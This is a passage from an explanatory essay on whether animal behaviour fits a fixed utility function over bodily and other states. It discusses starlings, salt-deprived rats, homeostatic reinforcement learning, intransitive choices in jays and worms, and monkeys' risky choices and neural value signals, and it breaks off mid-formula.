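The related preference for rewards that follow hard work has replicated less reliably. *Within-trial contrast* (2008) discusses two failures to replicate it in pigeons. It attributes one to too little training, since the effect often needs 35 to 65 sessions, and the other to the birds' earlier experiments, in which food had been scarce. Either explanation could be right, but both were proposed after the failures. To test the first, researchers could fix the amount of training in advance and see whether the preference appears.

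Past rewards can also affect choices when hunger during learning is not a factor. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish normally prefer two shrimps to one. After six trials in which they got a small reward for choosing one shrimp over none, they chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Cuttlefish that had simply eaten six small shrimps still preferred two, so a full stomach does not explain the change. A utility function over only the number of shrimps and present hunger cannot describe these choices, but one that also includes a learned value for the single shrimp could.

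Biologists disagree about why such memories evolved. Kacelnik and colleagues think the memories are probably useful in nature, where a food that an animal usually finds when hungry tends to do it more good. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston had modelled how natural selection could produce state-dependent valuation, but *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) argues that a simpler rule, based on limited computing ability, does better in the environment they described. A fixed function can describe the starlings' choices whichever side is right, but the answer affects whether we should expect the same kind of memory in other animals.

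Early hunger can also have effects that aren't tied to particular foods. In *The memory of hunger*, Bloxham, Bateson and colleagues (2014) studied adult starling siblings that had faced either high or low competition for food as chicks. The two groups no longer differed in size, weight or surroundings. The researchers offered them mealworms containing quinine, a bitter toxin. The birds ate more of these worms while living on a poor diet, as their present need would predict, but competition in the nest also affected how many they ate. One stored value per food, set by hunger when the bird learned about it, doesn't explain this. A utility function would also need a variable for the bird's early life, which its present weight doesn't capture.

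## Rats deprived of salt and a utility function over bodily states

Starlings chose between keys according to how hungry they had been during training, regardless of how hungry they were when choosing. Rats' response to salt can instead depend on their current bodily state. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats to avoid a lever and then got them to approach it by changing only their bodily state.

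Each rat had a tube that delivered fluid into its mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by an identifying sound, the rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and another lever signalled nothing. The rat received the squirts regardless of what it did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

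After at least 50 pairings of lever and squirt, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which mimic sodium deficiency and produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so this state was new to them. The researchers then showed them the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. None of them had tasted the salt solution since the injections. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change significantly, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the injections had not just made them more interested in levers in general.

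Later that day the researchers turned the squirts back on, and the rats mostly responded to the salt with the licking movements they normally make for sugar. Tasting the salt didn't make the lever more attractive than it already was. After five days with free access to salt, the lever had lost part of its appeal. The rats had not tasted the 9% solution again during those days, but they had been drinking a weaker one, so they could have learned something about salt.

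A stored value for the lever cannot explain the sudden approach. Suppose each squirt during training was worth −1 to the rat. The learning rule that described the starlings would bring the lever's value close to −1, and nothing before the test could have raised it. Storing a separate value for each bodily state doesn't help either. The rats had never experienced the lever while short of sodium, so its value in that state would still be at its starting point of 0, and they should have been indifferent to it.

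A better explanation has two parts. The rat remembers that the lever means salt, which is a belief, and it has a utility function that depends on its sodium level:

u(salt, normal sodium) = −1,
u(salt, low sodium) = 1.

Only the rats' sodium level, or at least the body's signals of it, changed overnight; the belief and the function stayed the same. If we had to wait for the test to learn the second number, the function would only record what the rats did, so we need a theory that gives us the number beforehand.

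Robinson and Berridge's model, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, adds the logarithm of a factor κ, which represents the current bodily state, to the value learned in training. In the training state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If log κ rises to 2 when sodium is low, the lever's value goes from −1 to 1. But the model requires only that κ become much larger, and doesn't derive the size of κ from how much sodium the rat lacks.

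### Drive as distance from a set point

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) presents the most explicit theory of a fixed utility function over agent states. It builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's proposal in the 1940s that animals find something rewarding when it reduces a bodily need.

The theory lists the bodily variables that an animal has to regulate, such as its sodium, energy and temperature. Each variable h has a set point h*, the level that is best for the animal. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

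D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

Here H stands for all the variables together, and n and m are numbers that control the shape of the function. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

If n and m are both 2, a rat that is 4 units short of energy and at its set point for sodium has a drive of 4. A squirt of salt that adds 3 units of sodium would put the rat 3 units over that set point and raise its drive to √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the reward is −1. If the rat is instead 3 units short of sodium, its drive starts at 5 and the same squirt lowers it to 4, so the reward is 1.

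| Rat's sodium | Drive before | Reward for salt | Reward for sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the set point | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 units short | 5 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, but we did not have to build in the change of sign for salt. Any squirt that moves a well-supplied rat away from its set point and a deprived rat towards it will be punishing for the well-supplied rat and rewarding for the deprived one.

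The theory also predicts, in the last column, that sugar is worth less to the rat that also lacks sodium, because one pressing need reduces the value of satisfying others. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals behave this way, for example when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. But Robinson and Berridge found no detectable drop in the rats' approach to the sugar lever, though twelve rats could be too few to reveal a small one. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites work on water and sodium, including a 2025 study, as evidence that needs do compete in this way. Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts some drop because it requires n > m > 1. If m were 1 and n were 2, the drive would be a plain sum of squares and sugar would be worth 16 to both rats.

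The same requirement makes the simulated animals avoid risk. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single variable is the square of the shortage, so a rat that is 2 units short has a drive of 4. One unit of food for certain reduces the drive to 1. An equal chance of nothing or two units leaves it at 4 or 0, an average of 2, so the certain unit is better.

In the original theory, an animal with more energy than its set point gets a reward for losing some. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a more recent variant that counts only shortages, so a sated agent has no reason to make itself hungry again. This makes sense for energy, which animals can store as fat. It fits sodium less well, because a rat with normal sodium would be indifferent to the salty squirt, but the real rats found it disgusting.

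### Rewards for change and a function over states

The reward for a squirt depends on two states, the one before it and the one after, so it might seem that the theory needs a utility function over transitions. Keramati and Gutkin proved that it doesn't, provided the animal discounts future rewards. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. For any path that ends at the set point, the total discounted reward is

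(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The last bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set point. The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by making this total as small as possible.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the drive starts at 5. An animal that goes from 5 to 1 to 0 earns 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9. One that goes from 5 to 4 to 0 earns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Without discounting, both would earn 5, and so would an animal that let its drive climb to 50 before bringing it down to 0. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy. But that conclusion depends on defining reward as the change in drive. An animal whose reward at each moment was −D would have a reason to stay near its set point even if it didn't discount.

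An agent that follows the theory perfectly therefore maximises the discounted sum of −D, which is a single fixed function over agent states. If the theory described all of a rat's behaviour, DragonGod's claim would be false for rats.

The theory can be tested because researchers can measure a rat's sodium without knowing what the rat will do next. In *Uncovering the 'state'*, Langdon, Song and Niv give a more general definition of a state, in which two histories put an agent in the same state if it would respond to everything that follows with exactly the same actions. This definition is useful for studying how animals represent a task, but it would make a utility function over states impossible to refute, because two rats that behaved differently would by definition be in different states.

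### What the rat expects from a taste

The body takes a while to absorb food, but animals respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate food's effect from its taste and smell, and that this estimate, written K̂, replaces K in the reward. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. But how soon they stopped pecking depended on the total amount of water they had received by both routes. According to the theory, the taste of water made pecking rewarding, while the water itself removed the thirst.

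The same idea explains why sodium-deprived rats drink lithium chloride, which stimulates the nerve fibres for the taste of sodium but doesn't restore sodium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, simulated rats that could choose between sodium and potassium or between sodium and lithium. They adjusted six parameters, including the set point and the learning rate, until the simulated rats took about 10% of their fluid from the potassium bottle, as real rats had. The simulated rats then drank sodium and lithium about equally, which follows almost directly from the assumption that the two taste the same.

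They also compared the simulation with the release of dopamine, which is widely thought to signal when a reward is better than expected. In five real rats, the first five squirts of salt released more dopamine than the next five, and the simulated signal fell by a similar amount. This is encouraging, but data from five rats are too limited to distinguish between models that predict roughly similar falls. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its normal level when the rats had enough sodium, and strongly increased it when they lacked sodium. According to the paper, no other food is known to switch between punishing and rewarding in this way, so salt may be an unusually favourable case for the theory. However, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives temperature as an example outside food, since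 warmth is pleasant to someone who is cold and coolness to someone who is hot.

The simulated rats stored a value for each drink and updated it only when they tried that drink. One learned to avoid lithium after it had restored its sodium. When it ran short of sodium again, it returned to lithium only after taking a sip at random, whereas Robinson and Berridge's real rats needed no such sip. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version in which the animal predicts what an action will bring and calculates how much that would reduce its drive from its present state. This version could reverse a preference immediately. Both versions have the same drive function, so knowing the function is not enough to predict what a rat will do.

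Real rats may use both methods. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, sodium-deprived rats did not act to get salt until they had tasted it again. The two researchers suggest that a distinctive signal for salt, such as the lever in their own experiment, can become attractive at once, whereas decisions about actions often rely on memories of how good the results were. If so, a function over sodium alone would describe how rats respond to the lever. Describing how they decide what to do for salt would also require stored values in the state, as it did for the starlings.

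### Sweeteners, brain stimulation and curiosity

Animals also work for things that don't appear to satisfy any bodily need, such as saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the taste leads animals to overestimate how much saccharin will reduce their drive. On this view the utility function stays fixed and the animal has a false belief, as with lithium.

This answer can be tested if the animal learns from experience. In the model of Duriez and colleagues, each drink moves the estimate part of the way towards the true effect K, the same kind of rule that described the starlings' stored values. For saccharin K is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate shrinks by a tenth with each drink and falls to about 12% of its original value after twenty. An animal that still loved saccharin after hundreds of drinks would not be learning in this way. Keramati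 and Gutkin allow that evolution may have set some estimates, but an estimate that no experience can correct is hard to distinguish from a simple liking for sweetness.

For very tasty foods, the model adds a bonus T to the reward, whatever the animal needs. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, each bite adds 1 unit of energy, and T is 6. With plain food, the rat stops at its set point. With tasty food, it keeps eating until it is 3 units above, because the bite that takes it from 2 to 3 units above gives a reward of 4 − 9 + 6 = 1, while the next bite would give 9 − 16 + 6 = −1.

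Keramati and Gutkin show that the rat would eat the same amount if it got no bonus but had a set point 3 units higher, or if it underestimated its reserves by 3 units. We therefore can't infer from how much it eats whether it enjoys the taste, needs more food or misjudges its reserves. As with the chess player, errors and goals can produce the same behaviour. A rat that stops at different energy levels for different foods doesn't fit a function over its true energy level alone, but it would fit one fixed function over energy and taste.

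Brain stimulation is harder to explain with a utility function over bodily states. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever for an electric current to certain parts of the brain. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes a more recent experiment in which mice turned a wheel to get one-second bursts of light that activated their dopamine neurons. Turning it one way gave a 70% chance of a burst and turning it the other way gave a 10% chance, and the researchers swapped the two directions without warning. The mice kept adjusting their choices to get more stimulation, even though a utility function over their need for food, water and salt would rank both directions equally, since neither provided any of these.

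A defender of the theory could say that the stimulation mimics the brain's signal that a need is being met, which is plausible given the role the theory assigns to dopamine. Alternatively, we could add dopamine activity to the agent's state and say that mice prefer more of it. But Keramati and Gutkin wanted to define reward by bodily stability because psychologists tend to define it as whatever animals seek, and this addition would come close to doing the same.

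They acknowledge that the theory doesn't yet cover rewards without a known regulatory system, including novelty and company. Yoshida and colleagues consider curiosity compatible with the theory. AI researchers often give learning agents a bonus for visiting unexplored states or for being surprised, and such a bonus could help a homeostatic agent find food and water. But a corridor is new only once, so a utility function that includes the bonus must also depend on where the animal has been. If animals explore only to find food later, −D is enough without the bonus. Researchers could test this by checking whether animals keep exploring long after it has stopped leading to anything they need.

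### Set points that move

Some behaviour looks as if the set point has moved. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave rats a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. One explanation, called allostasis, is that the body adjusts its set points to prepare for expected demands.

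Keramati and Gutkin explain the result with a fixed set point and some foresight. Warming up early causes a small deviation from the set point but prevents a larger one, and their simulated rats learned to warm up early. They also predict that animals can learn new actions to prevent deviations, such as pressing a lever for heat when a signal precedes cold. In their view, allostasis involves only reflexes.

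Yoshida and colleagues treat fever similarly. Suppose an infection puts a rat's immune system 4 units from its set point, but its temperature is normal. The drive is 4 and stays there if nothing changes. A fever of 3 units raises the drive to 5, but if it ends the infection by the next step, the drive falls to 3 and then to 0 as the fever passes. Over three steps, the total drive is 8 with the fever and 12 without it. Under a fixed function, a temporary fever can therefore lower the total drive, even though the drive at any one moment is lowest when temperature is normal.

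Addiction may involve a real change in the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that drug tolerance could be a rise in the level the body treats as ideal, and Yoshida and colleagues report that an allostatic version of the theory reproduces escalating cocaine use and relapse. Suppose the set point for some effect of a drug rises from 10 to 12. A level of 10 used to mean no drive and now means a drive of 2, so no fixed function over the level alone can describe the animal. But

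u(h, h*) = −|h − h*|

is a fixed function over the level and the set point together. This is the same step that let one function describe the coffee drinker once the outcomes included her tiredness.

The function predicts something only if we know how the set point moves. If each dose raises it by a known amount, we can calculate it from the animal's record of doses and predict how much the animal will take next. But if we infer the set point from how much the animal takes, any amount will fit. Theories of body weight face a similar difficulty. Some biologists think a stable weight is the point where opposing processes balance, with no set point involved. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always describe such a balance by a drive function with its minimum at that weight. If so, a stable weight is no evidence that the body has a set point in any stronger sense.

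If the function includes the set point, an animal with a level of 10 and a set point of 12 can reduce its drive to zero either by taking more of the drug or by returning its set point to 10. The function ranks the two equally, so, oddly, a far-sighted animal should be willing to work for a treatment that lowers its set point. If the animal instead judges every future by its present set point, its utility function changes each time the set point moves, and DragonGod's claim holds for that animal.

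Other extensions raise the same issue outside the body. Yoshida and colleagues cite a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. Someone who saves $10,000 and then decides that she needs $20,000 has moved her set point, so the utility function has to include her current goal. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents can be given information about a partner's internal state, which alone does not change an agent's utility function. The function can also stay the same if the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state. The agent then has a reason to help, because helping reduces its own drive.

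Yoshida and colleagues also discuss a version by Dulberg and colleagues (2023) in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete over what the agent does. This improved performance in complex environments. Each learner has a fixed function, but the agent as a whole need not have a single one.

Yoshida and colleagues describe a proposal that, in depression, part of the loss of pleasure in eating and similar activities comes from a distortion of the drive function itself. This departs further from a fixed function, because describing a patient whose drive function changes when she falls ill and changes back when she recovers would require two functions, or one that also takes her illness as an input.

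## Bees, jays and monkeys tested for consistent choice

A utility function over agent states can include an animal's hunger, sodium level and set points. But some animals, such as gray jays, also seem to have preferences that depend on which other options are available, even when the animal itself hasn't changed.

In the autumn of 1997, a biologist tested twelve wild but fairly tame gray jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario. Gray jays can hide hundreds of pieces of food in a day and rely on these stores through the winter. To collect raisins for storage, each jay had to hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes. Each tube was open at only one end, so going further in presumably put a jay in more danger from predators. Option a was one raisin 28 cm inside the tube, b was two raisins at 42 cm, and c was three raisins at 56 cm. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair of options, and the order of the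 pairs varied between jays.

| Choice | Average of the twelve jays | Lowest and highest jay |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 71% | 56% and 86% |
| b over c | 82% | 72% and 100% |
| a over c | 48% | 32% and 60% |

A fixed utility function over raisins and distance would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) to describe these jays, and they should then have strongly preferred a to c. In the logit model, the first two averages imply that they would choose a over c about 92% of the time.

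The model of He and Natenzon, in which noise varies from pair to pair, doesn't fit the jays' choices either. It requires a jay to choose a over c more often than it chooses a over b or b over c, whichever is less frequent. All twelve jays chose a over c less often than either.

The evidence for an actual cycle is weaker. Five jays chose c over a on more than half of their visits, but 50 choices is a small sample. The preference for c was statistically significant in three of the five when each bird was considered separately, but in none of them after correcting for the twelve birds tested.

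A jay might also have switched between several transitive rankings from visit to visit. No transitive ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so at most two of these could be true on any one visit, and the three percentages could add up to at most 200. The jays' averages add up to 71 + 82 + 52 = 205, and eight of the twelve jays were above 200, but this is too close to the limit to rule out switching. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that anyone who claims to have found intransitive individuals needs evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. But a jay that switches between rankings doesn't have a single fixed utility function over these options either.

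The jays' growing stores of food are another possible explanation. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggested this for a different experiment, in which one group of jays had collected about 62 raisins before the test and another about 25. But in the tube experiment, every jay was adding to its store, and only one jay's preference between a and c drifted detectably over the 50 visits.

The jays may simply have compared the differences between the options. One extra raisin may not have seemed worth going 14 cm further in, while two extra raisins seemed worth about 28 cm. No utility function over single options can reproduce this, because

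u(c) − u(a) = [u(c) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(a)].

Both bracketed terms are negative, so their sum must be too. A jay that gives little weight to small differences in food and a lot to large ones doesn't fit this equation, and describing its choices requires a function over pairs of options.

### Bees, worms and slime moulds

In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported intransitive preferences in some honeybees. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes how the bees chose between artificial flowers that ranged from A, which was short with a poor reward, to D, which was long with a rich one. As with the jays, better rewards were harder to reach. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* instead lists bees among the animals that choose transitively. Both accounts could be right, since only some of Shafir's bees were inconsistent.

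Transitive choices are also weaker evidence of consistent preferences than they may seem, because random choices are usually transitive too. An animal that chose at random once between each pair of three options could produce eight patterns of choice, only two of which are cycles, so it would look transitive 75% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males transitively, judging by how long they spent near each one. Random choice would have produced about 30, so the difference is only about six fish, though it is statistically significant (p = 0.016).

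Random choices can also produce cycles in an animal with a fixed utility function. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungrier. One monkey, Ada, had several cycles in her choices when she was full. As with the starlings, a well-fed animal loses less utility from a mistake, so noise determines more of its choices.

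*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a cycle in the odour preferences of *C. elegans*, a roundworm. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Noise is a poor explanation for this cycle, and the researchers ruled out that it came from pooling worms with different transitive rankings. However, they found it by looking through many combinations of odours and then adjusting the doses, so it shows that cycles can happen but not that they are common.

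The researchers traced the cycle to single sensory neurons, in which one odour can alter the response to another but not vice versa. Suppose odours P, Q and R produce responses of 3, 2 and 1, but R reduces the response to P to 0.5. The worm then prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. A fixed utility function can describe these preferences only if each outcome includes both the odour the worm approaches and the other odour present.

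The same species seems much more consistent when choosing between foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose as if they maximised utility. Its test was stricter than checking pairwise choices for transitivity, because it also accounted for how much of each food was available. Choices between single items can't show whether an animal prefers more of a food to less, and an animal that didn't wouldn't fit any ordinary utility function over food.

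An animal can rank every pair of options transitively and still change its preferences when a third option appears. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported in 2011 that this happens in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no brain. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, the slime mould's preference between foods of different quality changed when it had more foods to choose from. House-hunting ants of the genus *Temnothorax* avoid such changes in some situations. The paper treats positive feedback as the key mechanism in collective decisions. For example, when ants recruit others to a nest site, a small early lead can grow into a large one, so the colony's decision may depend on how the ants divide up at the start.

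*Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings* (Bateson, 2002) compared starlings' choices between two options with their choices among three and found no overall violation of transitivity or regularity. However, the birds' preference was stronger when there were three options, so a fixed ranking could describe what they tended to choose but not how reliably they chose it.

Menus can also matter while an animal is learning. Solvi, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report in *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options* that when bumblebees compare flowers they met in separate settings, they remember only how each flower ranked in its own setting. A bee would then prefer the best flower from a poor patch to the second-best flower from a rich patch, even if the latter held more nectar. A utility function over nectar would not describe these choices, though one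 over remembered ranks could.

### How an animal can cycle and still maximise survival

Natural selection should remove inconsistent preferences if they leave animals with less food or safety. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal can have intransitive preferences even when it chooses as well as it can. This can happen because an option the animal rejects now may still be available later, which can insure the animal against bad luck.

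A two-day example shows how this works. Suppose a bird will starve unless it eats at least once in the next two days. Once it has eaten, it can stay safely at home. It can feed at one of three sites:

| Site | Chance of being killed on a visit | Chance of food if it survives the visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 100% |

Only two sites are open, and the same two will be open tomorrow. If A and B are open and the bird finds no food today, its best choice tomorrow is B, which it survives with a meal 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5% of the time. If C is open, its best choice tomorrow is C, which gives it an 80% chance. Its chances of surviving both days are therefore:

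- **A and B open.** Going to A today gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 54%. Going to B gives 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.425) ≈ 61%.
- **B and C open.** Going to B today gives 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 77%. Going to C gives 80%.
- **A and C open.** Going to A today gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. Going to C gives 80%.

The bird should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. It can risk trying site A, which is safe but unreliable, when C will be available tomorrow, but not when its only other option is B. The numbers in this example are invented. In Houston and colleagues' model, the choice also depends on the animal's reserves. When A and C are available, it should choose C if its reserves are at 14 units or less and A if they are higher.

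No function over feeding sites fits this bird, yet it is maximising the expected value of a very simple function:

u(alive after two days) = 1,
u(dead) = 0.

This function is fixed and ranges over agent states. The cycle appears only if we treat the sites as the outcomes. The case of the guest who stayed at home after his host offered him cocaine is similar, because he learned something from the menu that changed what he expected.

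We can test this explanation by making tomorrow's options independent of today's. Suppose the bird learns that tomorrow's pair of sites will be chosen at random. Its chance of surviving tomorrow if it is still hungry is then the average of 42.5%, 80% and 80%, or 67.5%. Going to A today now gives a 74% chance of surviving both days, B gives 71% and C gives 80%, whichever other site is open. The bird should therefore rank C first, A second and B third. If it still chose in a cycle after plenty of experience with random pairs, insurance would not explain its behaviour.

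John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston made a related argument in 2014 about animals that maximise their long-term rate of energy gain. Foods take different amounts of time to handle, and while an animal is busy with one, others may disappear or better ones may turn up. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the University of Bristol's summary of the work, gives the example of an animal that prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple. We can't infer from these preferences which it should prefer out of an orange and an apple.

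Suppose A provides 3 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, B provides 4 and takes 2 minutes, and C provides 5 and takes 3 minutes. In a rich season, each minute spent eating costs the animal 1.5 units that it could have gathered elsewhere. In a poor season, it costs 0.5 units. The net gains are:

| Season | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

If options A and B appear together only in rich seasons, as do B and C, while A and C appear together only in poor ones, an animal can tell the season from the pair it is offered. To maximise the total energy it has gathered by the end, its best choices are then A over B, B over C, and C over A.

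BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports Latty's comment that foraging animals rarely have all their options available at once, so it is plausible that wild animals treat the presence of an option as information. But it is much easier to show that an inconsistent animal could be maximising something than to show that it is, because we could explain almost any cycle in its choices if we were free to assume whatever we liked about what it expects.

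In the jay experiment, each pair of options stayed the same for 50 visits, so the present menu did predict the next one. But if the same pair is always available and the bird isn't about to starve, a bird that maximises food per minute should pick the option with the higher ratio of food to time. Ratios can be ranked from highest to lowest, so choices based on them can't form a cycle. Explaining the jays' choices would therefore require a further assumption, such as that they follow a rule that evolved where options come and go. The biologist who tested them considered an evolutionary explanation but didn't claim that the jays' inconsistency had benefited them.

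Martens and Huneman (2017) discuss the difference between economic rationality, which is about consistent choices, and biological rationality, which is about fitness. The starving bird is rational in the biological sense, even though its choices break an axiom when we describe its options as feeding sites. For the purposes of DragonGod's claim, the bird counts as a maximiser, provided we know what it expects and name survival as the domain before we see its choices.

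### Monkeys choosing juice

Rhesus monkeys in laboratories choose more consistently than the jays did. In 2017, Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz reported that monkeys' choices between combinations of two drinks fit basic principles of revealed preference, the economic theory that infers preferences from choices. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, which recorded neurons during similar choices, describes the method. The researchers offered a monkey two bundles at a time, each containing two liquids, and looked for bundles that the monkey liked equally. Joining these on a graph gives an indifference curve.

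Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 2 drops of juice with 6 of water and 4 drops of juice with 3 of water, and also between the second drink and 7 drops of juice with 1 of water. If a single utility function over drinks describes the monkey, it should also be indifferent between the first and third drinks, and adding juice to either should make the monkey prefer it. We can test both predictions with choices that we didn't use to draw the indifference curve through these drinks.

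Monkeys are useful for such tests because they can make far more choices than human volunteers. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* used the same design with people, who drank milkshakes with different amounts of fat and sugar. It explains that researchers can test the same monkey on new bundles, transitivity and changes in the number of options.

Schultz's group also tested the axioms for risky choices. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that monkeys comply with continuity. The test resembles the way we measured how much a traveller liked Bangkok. Suppose a monkey can have 0.4 ml of juice for certain, or a gamble that gives 0.6 ml with probability p and 0.05 ml otherwise. A monkey that cared only about the average amount would be indifferent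 when

0.6p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.4,

which gives p ≈ 64%. If it is actually indifferent at 50%, then 0.4 ml lies halfway between 0.05 and 0.6 ml on its utility scale.

Continuity is a fairly weak requirement. A monkey whose tastes changed completely every afternoon could satisfy it in the morning and again in the evening, with a different value of p each time. Independence, which is harder to satisfy, implies that if a monkey prefers one gamble to another, multiplying the chances of winning in both by the same number shouldn't change its preference.

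*Risky choice* studied three rhesus monkeys over thousands of choices and found that they violated independence. Their preferences seldom reversed, but they often became stronger or weaker. Suppose a monkey chooses a guaranteed 0.4 ml over a 75% chance of 0.6 ml on 80% of trials. Halving both chances gives it a choice between a 50% chance of 0.4 ml and a 37.5% chance of 0.6 ml. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, this also halves both expected utilities and the gap between them, so the logit model predicts that the monkey will choose the smaller amount about 67% of the time. A drop to 67% is therefore consistent with expected utility, but a drop to 40% is not.

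Changes in strength alone are thus poor evidence against expected utility. The researchers found stronger evidence when they fitted several models to the choices, and one that included probability weighting did better than expected utility. In such a model, an animal acts as though some probabilities were larger or smaller than they are. Suppose the utility of 0.4 ml is 0.7 and the utility of 0.6 ml is 1, and the monkey treats a 75% chance as 65%. It then prefers a certain 0.4 ml to a 75% chance of 0.6 ml, by 0.7 to 0.65. Now halve both chances, and suppose the monkey treats 50% as 45% but leaves 37.5% unchanged. A 50% chance of 0.4 ml is worth 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 and a 37.5% chance of 0.6 ml is worth 0.375, so the monkey's preference reverses.

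This monkey assigns each amount of juice a utility that stays fixed over time, but it doesn't rank gambles by expected utility. It literally fits DragonGod's claim, because strong coherence requires an agent to maximise an expected value. But a distorted view of probability can explain its choices without the contextual values DragonGod proposed. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) tested both species on independence and found that they made comparable choices.

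Training may explain some of the difference between monkeys and jays. The researchers who studied the three monkeys suggest that long experience with the gambles may have made outright reversals rare. A wild jay had only twelve practice visits before its tests. The monkeys may have had stable tastes from the start, or developed them by choosing between the same few rewards thousands of times. An experimenter could test this by offering a trained monkey unfamiliar foods in an unfamiliar setting.

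### Looking for utilities in the brain

To find out whether animals compute utilities or only behave as if they did, researchers have looked for neurons whose activity matches an animal's preferences. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between juices. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* extends this work to bundles of drinks. If a neuron represents utility, it should respond equally to two bundles the monkey likes equally, and more strongly or more weakly to a bundle the monkey prefers to both.

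Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested this idea in the amygdala, a structure deeper in the brain. They trained two male macaques, one for 24 months and the other for 18. On each trial in one task, a monkey saw a symbol showing the probability of a large reward, then a bar showing the reward's size. The monkey only had to keep looking, with no choice to make. In separate sessions, the researchers had it choose between safe and risky amounts to find which ones it liked equally.

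The neurons responded to both probability and size, and their responses were equal for rewards that the monkey liked equally. Grabenhorst and colleagues usually measured choices and neurons on different days, and preferences from one day matched brain activity on another, which is some evidence of stability. In a further task, the monkeys had to learn the probabilities, and neurons combined these with the size of the reward and then signalled the choice. This supports the idea that monkeys really compute something like utility. But the research used two highly trained animals and a few amounts of juice, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons would represent the value of a mate, a fight and a drink on one scale.

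Nor does a neural signal have to be fixed to guide a choice. Many neurons respond less to one input when there are others, which neuroscientists call normalisation. In a simple version, the response to option i is

Rᵢ = vᵢ / (s + the sum of v over all options),

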